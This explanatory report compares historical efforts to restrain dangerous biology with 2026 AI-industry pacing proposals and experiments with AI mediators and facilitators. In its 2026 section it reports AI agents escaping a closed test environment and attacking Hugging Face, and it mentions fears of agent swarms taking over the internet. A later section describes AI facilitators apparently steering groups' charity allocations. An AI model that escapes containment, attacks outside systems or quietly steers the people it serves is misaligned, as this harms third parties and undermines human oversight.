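Four attempts to restrain dangerous biology since the 1970s only partly fit the idea that groups fail to control risky technologies mainly because they lack foresight, communication or trust. If that idea is right, groups that have all three should usually succeed and groups that lack them should usually fail. But in one attempt, scientists overestimated the danger and still held back together. In another, years of discussion left the two sides about where they had started.

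### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues pointed out that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg put off the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking biologists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses. They acknowledged that they did not know whether the danger was real.

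In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk. Riskier work would need sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and a few experiments would have to wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of the research, turned the agreement into rules. Local committees checked the work, and scientists who broke the rules could lose their grants, but companies could choose whether to comply.

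As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause. They mostly followed the rules too, although a team in San Francisco racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of DNA before the NIH had certified it. The NIH began relaxing the rules in the late 1970s, as evidence grew that the experiments were safer than people had feared.

Restraint was easy in this case because the pause lasted seven months, few laboratories could do the experiments, many of them depended on public money, and everyone expected to resume the work. Biologists also had a selfish reason to act early, because politicians might otherwise have imposed harsher rules.

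### The pauses on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, usually to learn how it might evolve. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause to give governments and the public time to discuss the work. The pause lasted a year, until the researchers ended it in January 2013 for countries that had settled their safety rules. Nobody inspected the laboratories, but the field was small and its leading members had all signed the announcement.

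In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The NIH could enforce the pause by withholding money, and it exempted some projects. Laboratories abroad or with private money were free to continue.

Officials then commissioned a risk assessment of about 1,000 pages and held public meetings. Supporters still thought the research would help the world prepare for pandemics, while opponents continued to think an escaped virus could start one. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and set up a panel to review the riskiest proposals. In May 2025 a presidential order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work while officials wrote a new policy.

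An AI mediator would probably have added little, because the two sides had already heard each other out at length. They disagreed about a small probability of enormous harm, which no experiment could safely measure, and about whether the scientists who wanted to do the work should judge it.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. They knew what these weapons could do because several had built them. The United States had given up its programme in 1969.

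The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. At about the time the treaty came into force, Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine maker while secretly developing weapons. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found the story plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

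Lack of trust partly explains why the Soviet Union made biological weapons after signing a treaty that banned them. Ken Alibek, the former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. But the Soviet government also wanted the weapons, and the treaty made cheating easy. Even with better communication, it could have kept lying about its program.

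Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected it in 2001, partly because inspectors might learn commercial and military secrets. Structured transparency is meant to address that objection. It could make honest states more willing to accept inspection, but inspectors would still have to rely on a state like the Soviet Union to let them into the right building.

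### The warning against mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not affect it. They published a technical report of about 300 pages alongside the warning.

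A group of scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, unless new evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. Several of them had hoped to make mirror cells, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up her work towards that goal. The group left room for research on individual mirror molecules, which could be used in long-lasting drugs. More scientists, as well as funders, discussed the question at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025.

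As of 2026, the restraint still depends largely on persuasion and on funders' choices. Checking has been easy so far, because the scientists estimated in 2024 that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would take a large effort to build. For the same reason, nobody has yet had to give up a result they could soon achieve. Restraint will be harder if the intermediate steps become cheap, since a single optimistic laboratory could then go ahead on its own, as in the unilateralist's curse.

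### How far four cases can go

The mirror bacteria case supports the idea that foresight matters, because scientists who had wanted to build mirror bacteria stopped once they understood what the bacteria might do. Asilomar supports it less, because the biologists coordinated well even though they knew little about the risks. The flu researchers communicated a lot but never agreed. In the Soviet case, there was no way to catch a government that meant to cheat.

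Differences in how much each party had to give up explain the pattern at least as well. The molecular biologists paused some experiments for seven months. The mirror-cell researchers gave up a distant prospect, and they could partly achieve its main uses in other ways. The flu researchers were asked to give up their main line of work, and the Soviet military was asked to give up a weapon it thought its enemy still had.

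With only four cases, nobody can separate the effect of how much people had to give up from the effects of the number of laboratories, their source of money or the military value of the work, since these varied together. The cases show that competing scientists can sometimes stop, and that a signed treaty is not enough to ensure restraint. They can't show how often restraint succeeds, because people remember the dramatic episodes, while a technology that everyone quietly dropped leaves little trace. Hidden cheating also makes failures look like successes. For example, a list of restrained technologies drawn up in 1978 could well have included biological weapons.

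### AI companies in 2026

AI companies compete much more fiercely than the biologists of 1974 did, and far more money is at stake. Even so, in 2026 many people at these companies asked for a way to slow down.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. Its 1,386 signatories from leading AI companies include Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement names two obstacles: each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow everyone down together. John Schulman, a signatory at Thinking Machines, hoped it would help create common knowledge that such tools might be needed. Without common knowledge, players in an assurance game may keep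 going even though each would stop if it were sure the others would too.

That same month, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a closed environment during a test of hacking skills, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training and its work on its next model, Astra, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. By mid-August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the industry to a motor race under a caution flag, although the companies had made no formal agreement to slow down.

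On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps for pacing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what other companies did. Amodei writes that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for people to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one at OpenAI could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

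Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed different versions of Amodei's proposal within hours, according to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Under Musk's version, a company could keep using its strongest models to build stronger ones, the process that worries Amodei most.

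### The law as an obstacle

The next obstacle was American antitrust law, which the usual models of racing leave out. It forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and a joint slowdown can look like such an agreement. An existing law protects some joint research, but Holland & Knight considers the protection only partial. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver so that companies could hold certain safety conversations.

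Altman said two days after the essay that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. The next day its policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, for agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs don't claim the safety worries are fake and rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent.

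Open, recorded promises help rivals trust one another, but the record can also help a plaintiff who sues them. An AI mediator that collected conditional promises from laboratories would produce a record even more useful to a plaintiff.

AI companies have found it hard to get an antitrust waiver. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies fear a waiver would entrench the largest firms. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", in the words of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* similarly argues that heavy safety rules would crush newcomers, and points out that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts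 that racing is dangerous but notes that the company calling for a slower pace is winning, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

These objections show that outsiders can have good reasons to block an agreement that all the insiders want, without showing that the companies are insincere. Participants at Asilomar faced a milder form of the same complaint, that scientists were regulating themselves.

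### Governments, and Anthropic's delay

Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September. Its provisions for audits and internal controls have no legal force, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026). Four days earlier, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for sharing news of AI incidents with China and a regular dialogue on very advanced AI, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Such a channel might keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what they build.

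The US and Chinese governments moved apart on AI over the summer of 2026. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), Tanner, Kerry and colleagues describe an American order that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to new models before release, and explicitly rules out compulsory licences. Meanwhile, China was founding its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries had signed up to. Before a United Nations meeting on AI in July, most groups the organisers consulted ranked safety first, but governments ranked building their own capacity first. Better communication can reveal such differences in priorities, but it can't remove them.

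Anthropic acted alone again on 30 November. It postponed its next leading model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment and related work. Gangwar (2026) writes in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company also promised to wait 14 days before using a new model to help build later ones.

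Anthropic's delay is real, but smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time. Amodei said, however, that he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI should surpass people. Unlike the delay, which bound only Anthropic, their proposal was for everyone.

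### Which obstacles did the parties name?

The signatories of the July statement cited competitive pressure and a lack of tools as obstacles. In September Amodei cited commercial incentives, companies' unwillingness to cooperate voluntarily, antitrust law, slow legislation and the difficulty of checking on authoritarian states. In November he wrote that only a law could secure wide compliance.

Few of them complained of poor foresight, since they already expected serious danger and many said so in public. They also had little trouble reaching one another. Of the obstacles they listed, the proposed AI tools are best suited to verification. Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key to checking any promise about pace, and a tool that made such checks cheaper and less intrusive would be useful.

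AI tools played no documented part in reaching any of these commitments. Company executives and government officials made the agreements, and the evaluators are outside organisations with their own staff. The year's events therefore provide no direct evidence about whether AI mediators or forecasters would have helped.

The parties' explanations also need some caution, because a company that wants to keep going has an incentive to blame its rivals, the law or China. Amodei wants to slow down without the companies losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead, and he wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. China's leaders could reasonably ask what they would gain by joining a slowdown designed to keep them behind.

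### Is coordination as hard as people say?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, also focused on the pressure to race but drew a different lesson in his comment on the July statement. He wrote that no individual actor will stop alone, so everyone has to coordinate to survive.

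In *An easy coordination problem?* (April 2026), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, doubts that people have examined closely enough what makes an AI pause hard to coordinate. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say that AI could endanger humanity. They are rich, powerful and clever, and one of them has been a world champion at the board game Diplomacy. Grace asks whether the four, if they decided together that they wanted a mutual pause, would really be unable to win over the other people they needed or work out how to enforce it. They would also need China's leader, and she asks whether anyone has established that neither reason nor incentives could persuade him.

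Five months later the four men did publicly agree on something, within a day, which suggests she was right that nobody had tried very hard. But a lawsuit followed within a week, the administration was hostile, and by early December Anthropic and OpenAI had published separate plans but no joint limit. Her question, though, assumes that the four want to stop, and Amodei says he doesn't. The events of 2026 show how hard it was to agree on a modest slowdown while everyone kept building, but they are weaker evidence of what would happen if all four wanted a pause.

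Katja Grace argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that restraint of technology is common. Safety or ethical worries have greatly slowed nuclear power, human cloning, geoengineering and much medical research, although all of these probably have great economic value. US regulators blocked human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have often adopted similar limits without a treaty. Even when nobody objects to a technology, economic incentives to develop it can be weak. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

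She also thinks people picture coordination too narrowly, as a world treaty that every signatory wants to break. People can hold back without a treaty when they don't want to do something, which is why almost nobody eats sand. If AI is dangerous enough to the people building it, spreading good information could provide much of the restraint needed. Social disapproval can also restrain people who are not convinced of the danger.

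A simple game between two rivals shows how the chance of disaster affects whether they build a risky technology. Building costs 1, and a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that if one or both sides build, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed and each side loses 10. A side that builds alone then gets 9 half the time and −11 the other half, an average of −1, so it does better to hold back if its rival does. But if the rival builds, building gives −6 on average and holding back gives −10. Each side therefore wants to copy the other, as in an assurance game. With these payoffs, this is true for any chance of destruction between 45% and 90%. Below that range both sides always build, and above it neither does.

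Grace says that she made up the numbers. In a more detailed model, she finds that going slowly can be best even when unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the opponent is racing as fast as it can. This is because half of each side's safety work also benefits the other, so a careful side makes the winner safer even if it loses. The result would not hold if the winner ignored the loser's safety research. Still, the models undermine the common assumption that a rival's racing is always a reason to race.

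The best reply to Grace's list of restrained technologies predates it. In 2012, Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt wrote that they struggled to find a case of advanced economies slowing a technology that was vaguely defined, clearly profitable in many industries and risky only in a speculative, distant way. Nuclear power, by contrast, was confined to one sector, easy to define and visibly dangerous. Human cloning, which is on Grace's list, is also narrow and easy to recognise, whereas AI is used across most of the economy. The reply is somewhat weaker now because the dangers of AI are no longer only speculative, but it is still hard to say exactly what to restrict.

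Competition with China may be a weaker argument against slowing down than it looks. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American progress. If American companies held new models back for another six months, Chinese companies would have roughly six months' less progress to copy, so the gap might hardly change. Limiting American computing power would shrink the lead more, though it probably wouldn't eliminate it. Nobody has observed either situation, and Chinese companies might respond by doing more original research. But if these estimates are roughly right, the United States could slow down somewhat without first getting China's agreement.

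### Where should society stop?

In 2019 the researcher Steven Byrnes argued that however safe a given kind of AI is, someone will always be able to gain by building a more powerful and less safe kind. He thought arguments about feasibility often overlook this. Technical safety work can't remove that temptation, so society has to coordinate on not going further at some stage, and can only choose which stage.

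He proposed stopping at AI that only answers questions, often called an oracle. By then people would have most of the benefits, including advice on how to coordinate. A rule that an AI may only put pixels on a screen is also simple, and outside auditors might be able to check it. A rule that allowed AI to act in the world, but only in modest ways, would be far harder to check. An oracle would also take some work to convert into a dangerous agent, whereas a rogue employee might be able to make a safe agent dangerous just by removing its restraints.

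Byrnes assumed that someone could build an honest, safe oracle, which commenters on his post considered as hard as anything else in the field. In 2022 he added a note that the post has some errors and is "certainly not reflective of my current thinking", without saying which parts he rejects. The proposal is also out of date. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were well past the point where he wanted to stop, and any limit agreed now would have to distinguish among systems that already act. His general point still applies, since Amodei's proposed speed limit on AI that improves itself is another attempt to choose a stage at which to impose limits.

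Another objection applies to AI tools for collective decisions, because most of them also only give advice. One commenter quoted *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, a study of how AI could cause disaster, on AI advisers with a good record. People may lack the time, knowledge or confidence to check such an adviser's recommendations, and may come to approve them automatically. Competition makes this worse, because a trader who stops to think loses to one who doesn't, and an air force that waits for a human decision may lose the fight. Formally keeping a person in charge would then do little to slow the system down.

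Byrnes conceded that this would defeat his argument if it made every form of coordination impossible, but he had meant only to show that some forms are harder than others. The forum post *Coordination explosion before intelligence explosion...?* suggests that, before AI becomes very dangerous, it might greatly improve coordination by gathering what people know and passing it to whoever needs it. A commenter replied that coordination may be the last problem AI solves, because people have worked on it for a very long time.

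A committee that has to decide about a risky technology could be especially tempted to approve a trusted adviser's recommendations automatically. If disaster follows, its members can then blame the adviser rather than having to explain why they overruled the advice.

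## Experiments with AI mediators and facilitators

AI mediators played no documented part in the AI companies' safety commitments of 2026, so the best evidence on whether they help comes from controlled experiments with volunteers, which have had mixed results. In the best-known experiments, groups preferred statements written by an AI system to those written by people, and ended up less divided. In a later pair of studies, AI facilitators joined live discussions and did not measurably change how much people agreed, although they seem to have changed how some groups spent their money.

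### How the Habermas Machine works

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to write statements that people with different views would all endorse. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) compares it to a mediator who meets each party privately before proposing something to all of them.

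A group of about five people goes through these steps:

1. Each member spends five minutes writing a private opinion on a question, usually with reasons.
2. A language model uses the opinions to draft many possible statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts, from what each member wrote, how that member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the drafts that members will see. The members then rank these drafts themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
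5. Each member privately criticises the winner.
6. The machine writes new drafts that take the criticisms into account. The members rank them, then choose between the old winner and the new one.

The cycle could continue, but the experiments stopped after one round of criticism. Each question took about 15 minutes.

Here is an invented example with three members and two drafts. Ana, Ben and Chloe are discussing whether laboratories should publish the methods of experiments that make a flu virus more contagious. Under draft A, laboratories would publish everything after six months. Under draft B, they would publish their results but share the methods only with approved researchers. The second model predicts how strongly each person would endorse each draft, on a scale from 1 to 7:

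| Member | Draft A | Draft B | Predicted first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 5 | A |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | A |
| Chloe | 1 | 6 | B |

The machine uses only the order in which each person ranks the drafts, so A wins by two votes to one. Adding up the scores would have made B the winner, by 15 to 12. B would also have won under a rule based only on the unhappiest member's score. But *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that adding up scores assumes one person's strength of feeling is comparable with another's, and may reward people who exaggerate.

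Chloe then objects that a delay is useless if anyone can read the methods afterwards. The machine drafts a new version that has laboratories publish after six months but share the most dangerous steps only with approved researchers. Ben and Chloe prefer this to A, so it becomes the group's statement. The criticism round lets Chloe influence the statement even though she lost the first vote.

When the model writes many drafts, some will be near-copies of each other. If it wrote draft B in four slightly different ways, B's supporters might split their votes and let draft A win. The designers chose a voting rule that prevents this.

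The designers started with Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, and trained two copies on data from earlier groups, one on statements that people had rated highly and the other on how people had ranked drafts. When they removed parts of the system to see what mattered, they found that the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement of the statements.

### The comparison with human mediators

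The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, who discussed public policy questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatise the National Health Service.

Tessler and colleagues compared their AI mediator with human mediators in 75 groups of six. They picked one member of each group at random to be the mediator, trained that person to write good group statements, and promised a generous bonus for each statement the group liked best. The other members then compared the human mediator's statement with the AI's, and preferred the AI's 56% of the time.

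The result is narrower than the phrase "outperforms human mediators" in the paper's summary suggests. The human mediators were ordinary participants with a little training, and they only had to write a statement. A professional would normally question the parties and look for the interests behind their positions. The human mediators also had no criticism round, so they couldn't revise their statements in response to objections. The designers had trained the machine over several rounds to win the same kind of approval that the experiment measured.

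The machine's statements averaged 126 words, against 105 for the volunteers' statements, and people tend to rate longer statements more highly. But participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 judges found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The panel found no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

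Tessler and colleagues emphasize speed and scale more than the 56%. The machine wrote a statement in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes. The designers think a newer model could process a thousand opinions at once, though they tested the machine only on groups of up to five.

The evidence for the criticism round is stronger. In the three main samples, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have valued a text more after working on it, so the researchers ran a further test with 245 people. Everyone wrote criticisms, but some of the revised statements came from a version of the machine that was not given the criticisms. Participants preferred the statements from the version that received them.

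### Division, minorities and a citizens' assembly

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentage of a group that supported a position and the percentage that opposed it. A group of five scores 20 if it splits three to two, 60 if it splits four to one, and 100 if it is unanimous. Scores rose by about 8 points on average after a session with the AI mediator, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five discussions. In one of the three main samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

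To test whether people converge just from learning what others think, the researchers had 372 people read and rate each other's opinions without seeing any group statement. Their groups did not converge. This suggests that a mediated exchange reduces division more than silent reading does. But because these participants couldn't talk to one another, the comparison doesn't show how AI mediation compares with an ordinary conversation.

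The AI may not have been essential to this effect. An exploratory analysis found that groups converged by a similar amount in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that a good statement can bring people together whether a person or an AI writes it.

The machine could also have reduced division by neglecting minority opinions. To test for this, the researchers used software that represents texts as numbers to place every opinion and statement on a line from agreement to disagreement. In divided groups, an average of 29% of members were in the minority. The first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, and the revised statements gave them 0.36. A weight of 0 would put a statement at the majority's position, and a weight of 1 would put it at the minority's.

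The minority's influence over the final text was slightly greater than its share of the group. Even so, the majority grew more often than the minority, in 29% to 32% of discussions compared with 20% to 26%. A statement's position on a line also doesn't show whether it kept the minority's reasons or only softened the majority's conclusion.

In April and May 2023, the researchers tried the machine in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the British population in age, ethnicity, class and other respects. The members met for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions. Agreement within groups rose about as much as before. On five of the nine questions, there was some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups. Support for making it easier to seek asylum rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60%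 to 75%. Opinion on Brexit did not move. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) reports that Tessler described the shifts as small but significant, with little effect on deeply entrenched issues.

When many separate groups shift their views in the same direction, they may have found the better arguments, or the machine may have pushed them that way. The researchers checked for the second possibility and found that groups whose statements leaned more towards one side were not significantly more likely to move to that side. This is reassuring, but every group in the assembly used the machine, so nobody knows which way the same people would have moved if they had talked without it.

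The assembly also skipped the stage in which citizens' assemblies normally hear from experts. The machine does not check facts, and Tessler and colleagues warn that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. This matters more for a risky technology than for a question such as national pride. If members were mistaken about a virus, for example, they could unanimously endorse a clear, fair statement that repeated their mistakes.

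### Live facilitators and a charity budget

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, tested AI systems in live conversation. In two studies, also at Google DeepMind, groups of three people discussed by text chat how to divide real money among nine charities, with a total budget of $7,200. In each of three rounds, a group considered three of the charities. Members first wrote down their own preferred split, then talked for five minutes, then individually gave a final split.

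The first study had 204 participants and compared facilitators built on three commercial models. The second had 675 participants. Each group did three rounds, one without a facilitator and one with each of two kinds of facilitator. The summarising facilitator recapped what people had said and pointed out where they agreed. The other looked for specific problems, such as a silent member or a hasty agreement, and responded with a question or a prompt.

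Parisi and colleagues measured consensus with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that compares two kinds of disagreement. One is how much the members differ over the same charity. The other is how much the numbers would differ if someone shuffled them all together, ignoring which charity each was for. Alpha is 1 minus the first divided by the second. The researchers then rescaled it to run from 0 to 100. Three invented groups show how it works:

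| The three members' splits, in % | Alpha | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| 60/20/20, 60/20/20, 60/20/20 | 1 | 100 |
| 60/20/20, 60/20/20, 20/60/20 | 0.11 | 33 |
| 60/20/20, 20/60/20, 20/20/60 | −0.33 | 0 |

In the second row, the members differ by 40 points on two charities and agree on the third. The squared difference between two members' numbers for the same charity averages 711, and the squared difference between any two of the numbers averages 800, so alpha is 1 − 711/800, or about 0.11. Groups also had a reason to agree, because a higher score gave their choices more weight in the final donation.

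These are the averages from the second study:

| Measure | No facilitator | Summarising facilitator | Problem-spotting facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus before discussion | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Consensus after discussion | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality of messages (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard", out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

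Discussion raised consensus a great deal, and neither facilitator raised it significantly further. The facilitators had little room to help, because more than half of the groups without one reached a perfect score. They also did not measurably even out participation. Members sent slightly fewer messages when a facilitator was present, and the differences between talkative and quiet members hardly changed.

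Participants still preferred having a facilitator. Many said it kept the discussion organised or made sure everyone was heard, even though they had reported feeling just as heard without one. In the first study, they preferred the two wordier models, which wrote about five times as much as all three humans together. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion" and warn developers not to treat satisfaction as proof that a facilitator works.

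The facilitators may also have affected where the money went. Influencing what a group decides, as distinct from how well it agrees, is called steering. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less in rounds with the problem-spotting facilitator than in rounds without a facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. The average share in a set of three charities is 33%, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of that.

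None of the facilitators had been told to favour a cause, and the summarising one had been told not to suggest amounts. It seems from the transcripts that a facilitator can steer a group without suggesting amounts. When one member proposed an unusual split, the facilitator often repeated it in a tidy summary, which could make it look like a serious option and a natural starting point for compromise. A facilitator could have the same effect in a discussion about how long to pause a line of research by repeating the first number anyone mentioned.

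The evidence for steering is weaker than the evidence on consensus. The researchers did not plan the analysis in advance, and they looked at nine charities under two facilitators, so some differences would arise by chance. Chance probably doesn't fully explain the largest differences (p < 0.001). But the comparison uses final allocations, so the differences could also reflect what members wanted before they started talking. A study designed to measure steering would compare how each member's preferences changed with and without a facilitator.

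### Why both results can hold

The Habermas Machine reduced division and the charity facilitators did not, but the two experiments had different comparison groups. In the charity study, people without a facilitator could still talk to each other, and their consensus score rose by 29 points. The comparison group for the Habermas Machine could only read and rate. The machine might therefore do no better than five minutes of ordinary chat, at least on an easy subject.

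The topics also differed. People choosing between good charities have little to argue about, while people who disagree about immigration may not settle anything in five minutes. Parisi and colleagues expect that facilitation could help more when members have conflicting interests or different information.

The two systems also had different jobs. The Habermas Machine gives people a text to accept, reject or criticise, and they can write without interruption. A live facilitator has to judge when to speak, and it takes up time that members could use. In the second charity study, participants made 71 comments asking for the summarising facilitator to interrupt less.

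Training may also be part of the explanation. The Habermas Machine learned from many earlier groups what people would endorse, while the charity facilitators were general-purpose models given short instructions. Tessler and colleagues found some evidence that their small trained system did better than a larger, newer model given only instructions, so a live facilitator with similar training might do better than those in the charity study.

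The outcomes also differed, since one was endorsement of a statement and the other was a division of money between charities. A person can endorse a statement because it describes the disagreement fairly, without changing what they would do. People dividing money can't agree in this way, because every extra dollar for one charity comes from another. Decisions about risky technologies usually involve both shared statements and trade-offs of this kind. For example, governments might all endorse a statement that dangerous research needs "appropriate oversight" and then disagree about which experiments to stop.

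### Do groups make better decisions?

Neither the policy questions nor the charity budget had a right answer, so those experiments can't test whether AI helps groups judge well. To test that, researchers use a hidden-profile task. Each group member gets some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has, and the group can find the best option only if members share what they alone know. Groups often fail because they spend their time on the facts everyone already has. A safety committee has the same problem if an engineer, a virologist and an inspector each know about a different weakness in a laboratory.

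*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,475 people in 281 groups had to choose the best city for an imaginary sporting event. Some groups had no help, some got a single message urging them to share information, some had a human facilitator, and some had an AI facilitator built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The AI facilitator got groups to share more information, mainly by drawing in the least active members. But groups still didn't share enough, and neither the human nor the AI facilitator significantly improved the final choice.

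Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) got a better result in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, in which 138 groups of three chose among three candidates for an academic job. Each member saw six ratings for every candidate, four that the whole group saw and two that only they saw. The best candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings overall, but a different candidate looked best on each member's own sheet.

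The AI facilitator could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to contribute, or argue the opposing side when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. Whenever someone sent a message, one model scored how useful each of these would be, from 0 to 100. If the highest score was above 70, a second model wrote the facilitator's message; otherwise the facilitator sent nothing. It had no access to the candidates' ratings, so it couldn't reveal the answer.

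Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (33%) unanimously chose the right candidate. With an AI facilitator that spoke to the whole group, 26 of 46 (57%) did, and another 26 of 46 did when the AI messaged each member privately. The improvement is large but imprecisely estimated. For either kind of facilitator, the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly higher odds of success than without one to about six times the odds.

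The measure of success also makes the result harder to interpret. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate. The facilitators made groups much more likely to vote unanimously, which would raise the success rate even if individual members were no more likely to choose the right candidate.

If, for illustration, 60% of the groups without a facilitator voted unanimously, the effect that Córdova and colleagues report would mean a unanimous vote in about 86% of the groups whose members got private messages. If unanimous groups were right equally often in both cases, the increase in unanimity alone would raise the success rate from 33% to 47%, which would be more than half of the improvement.

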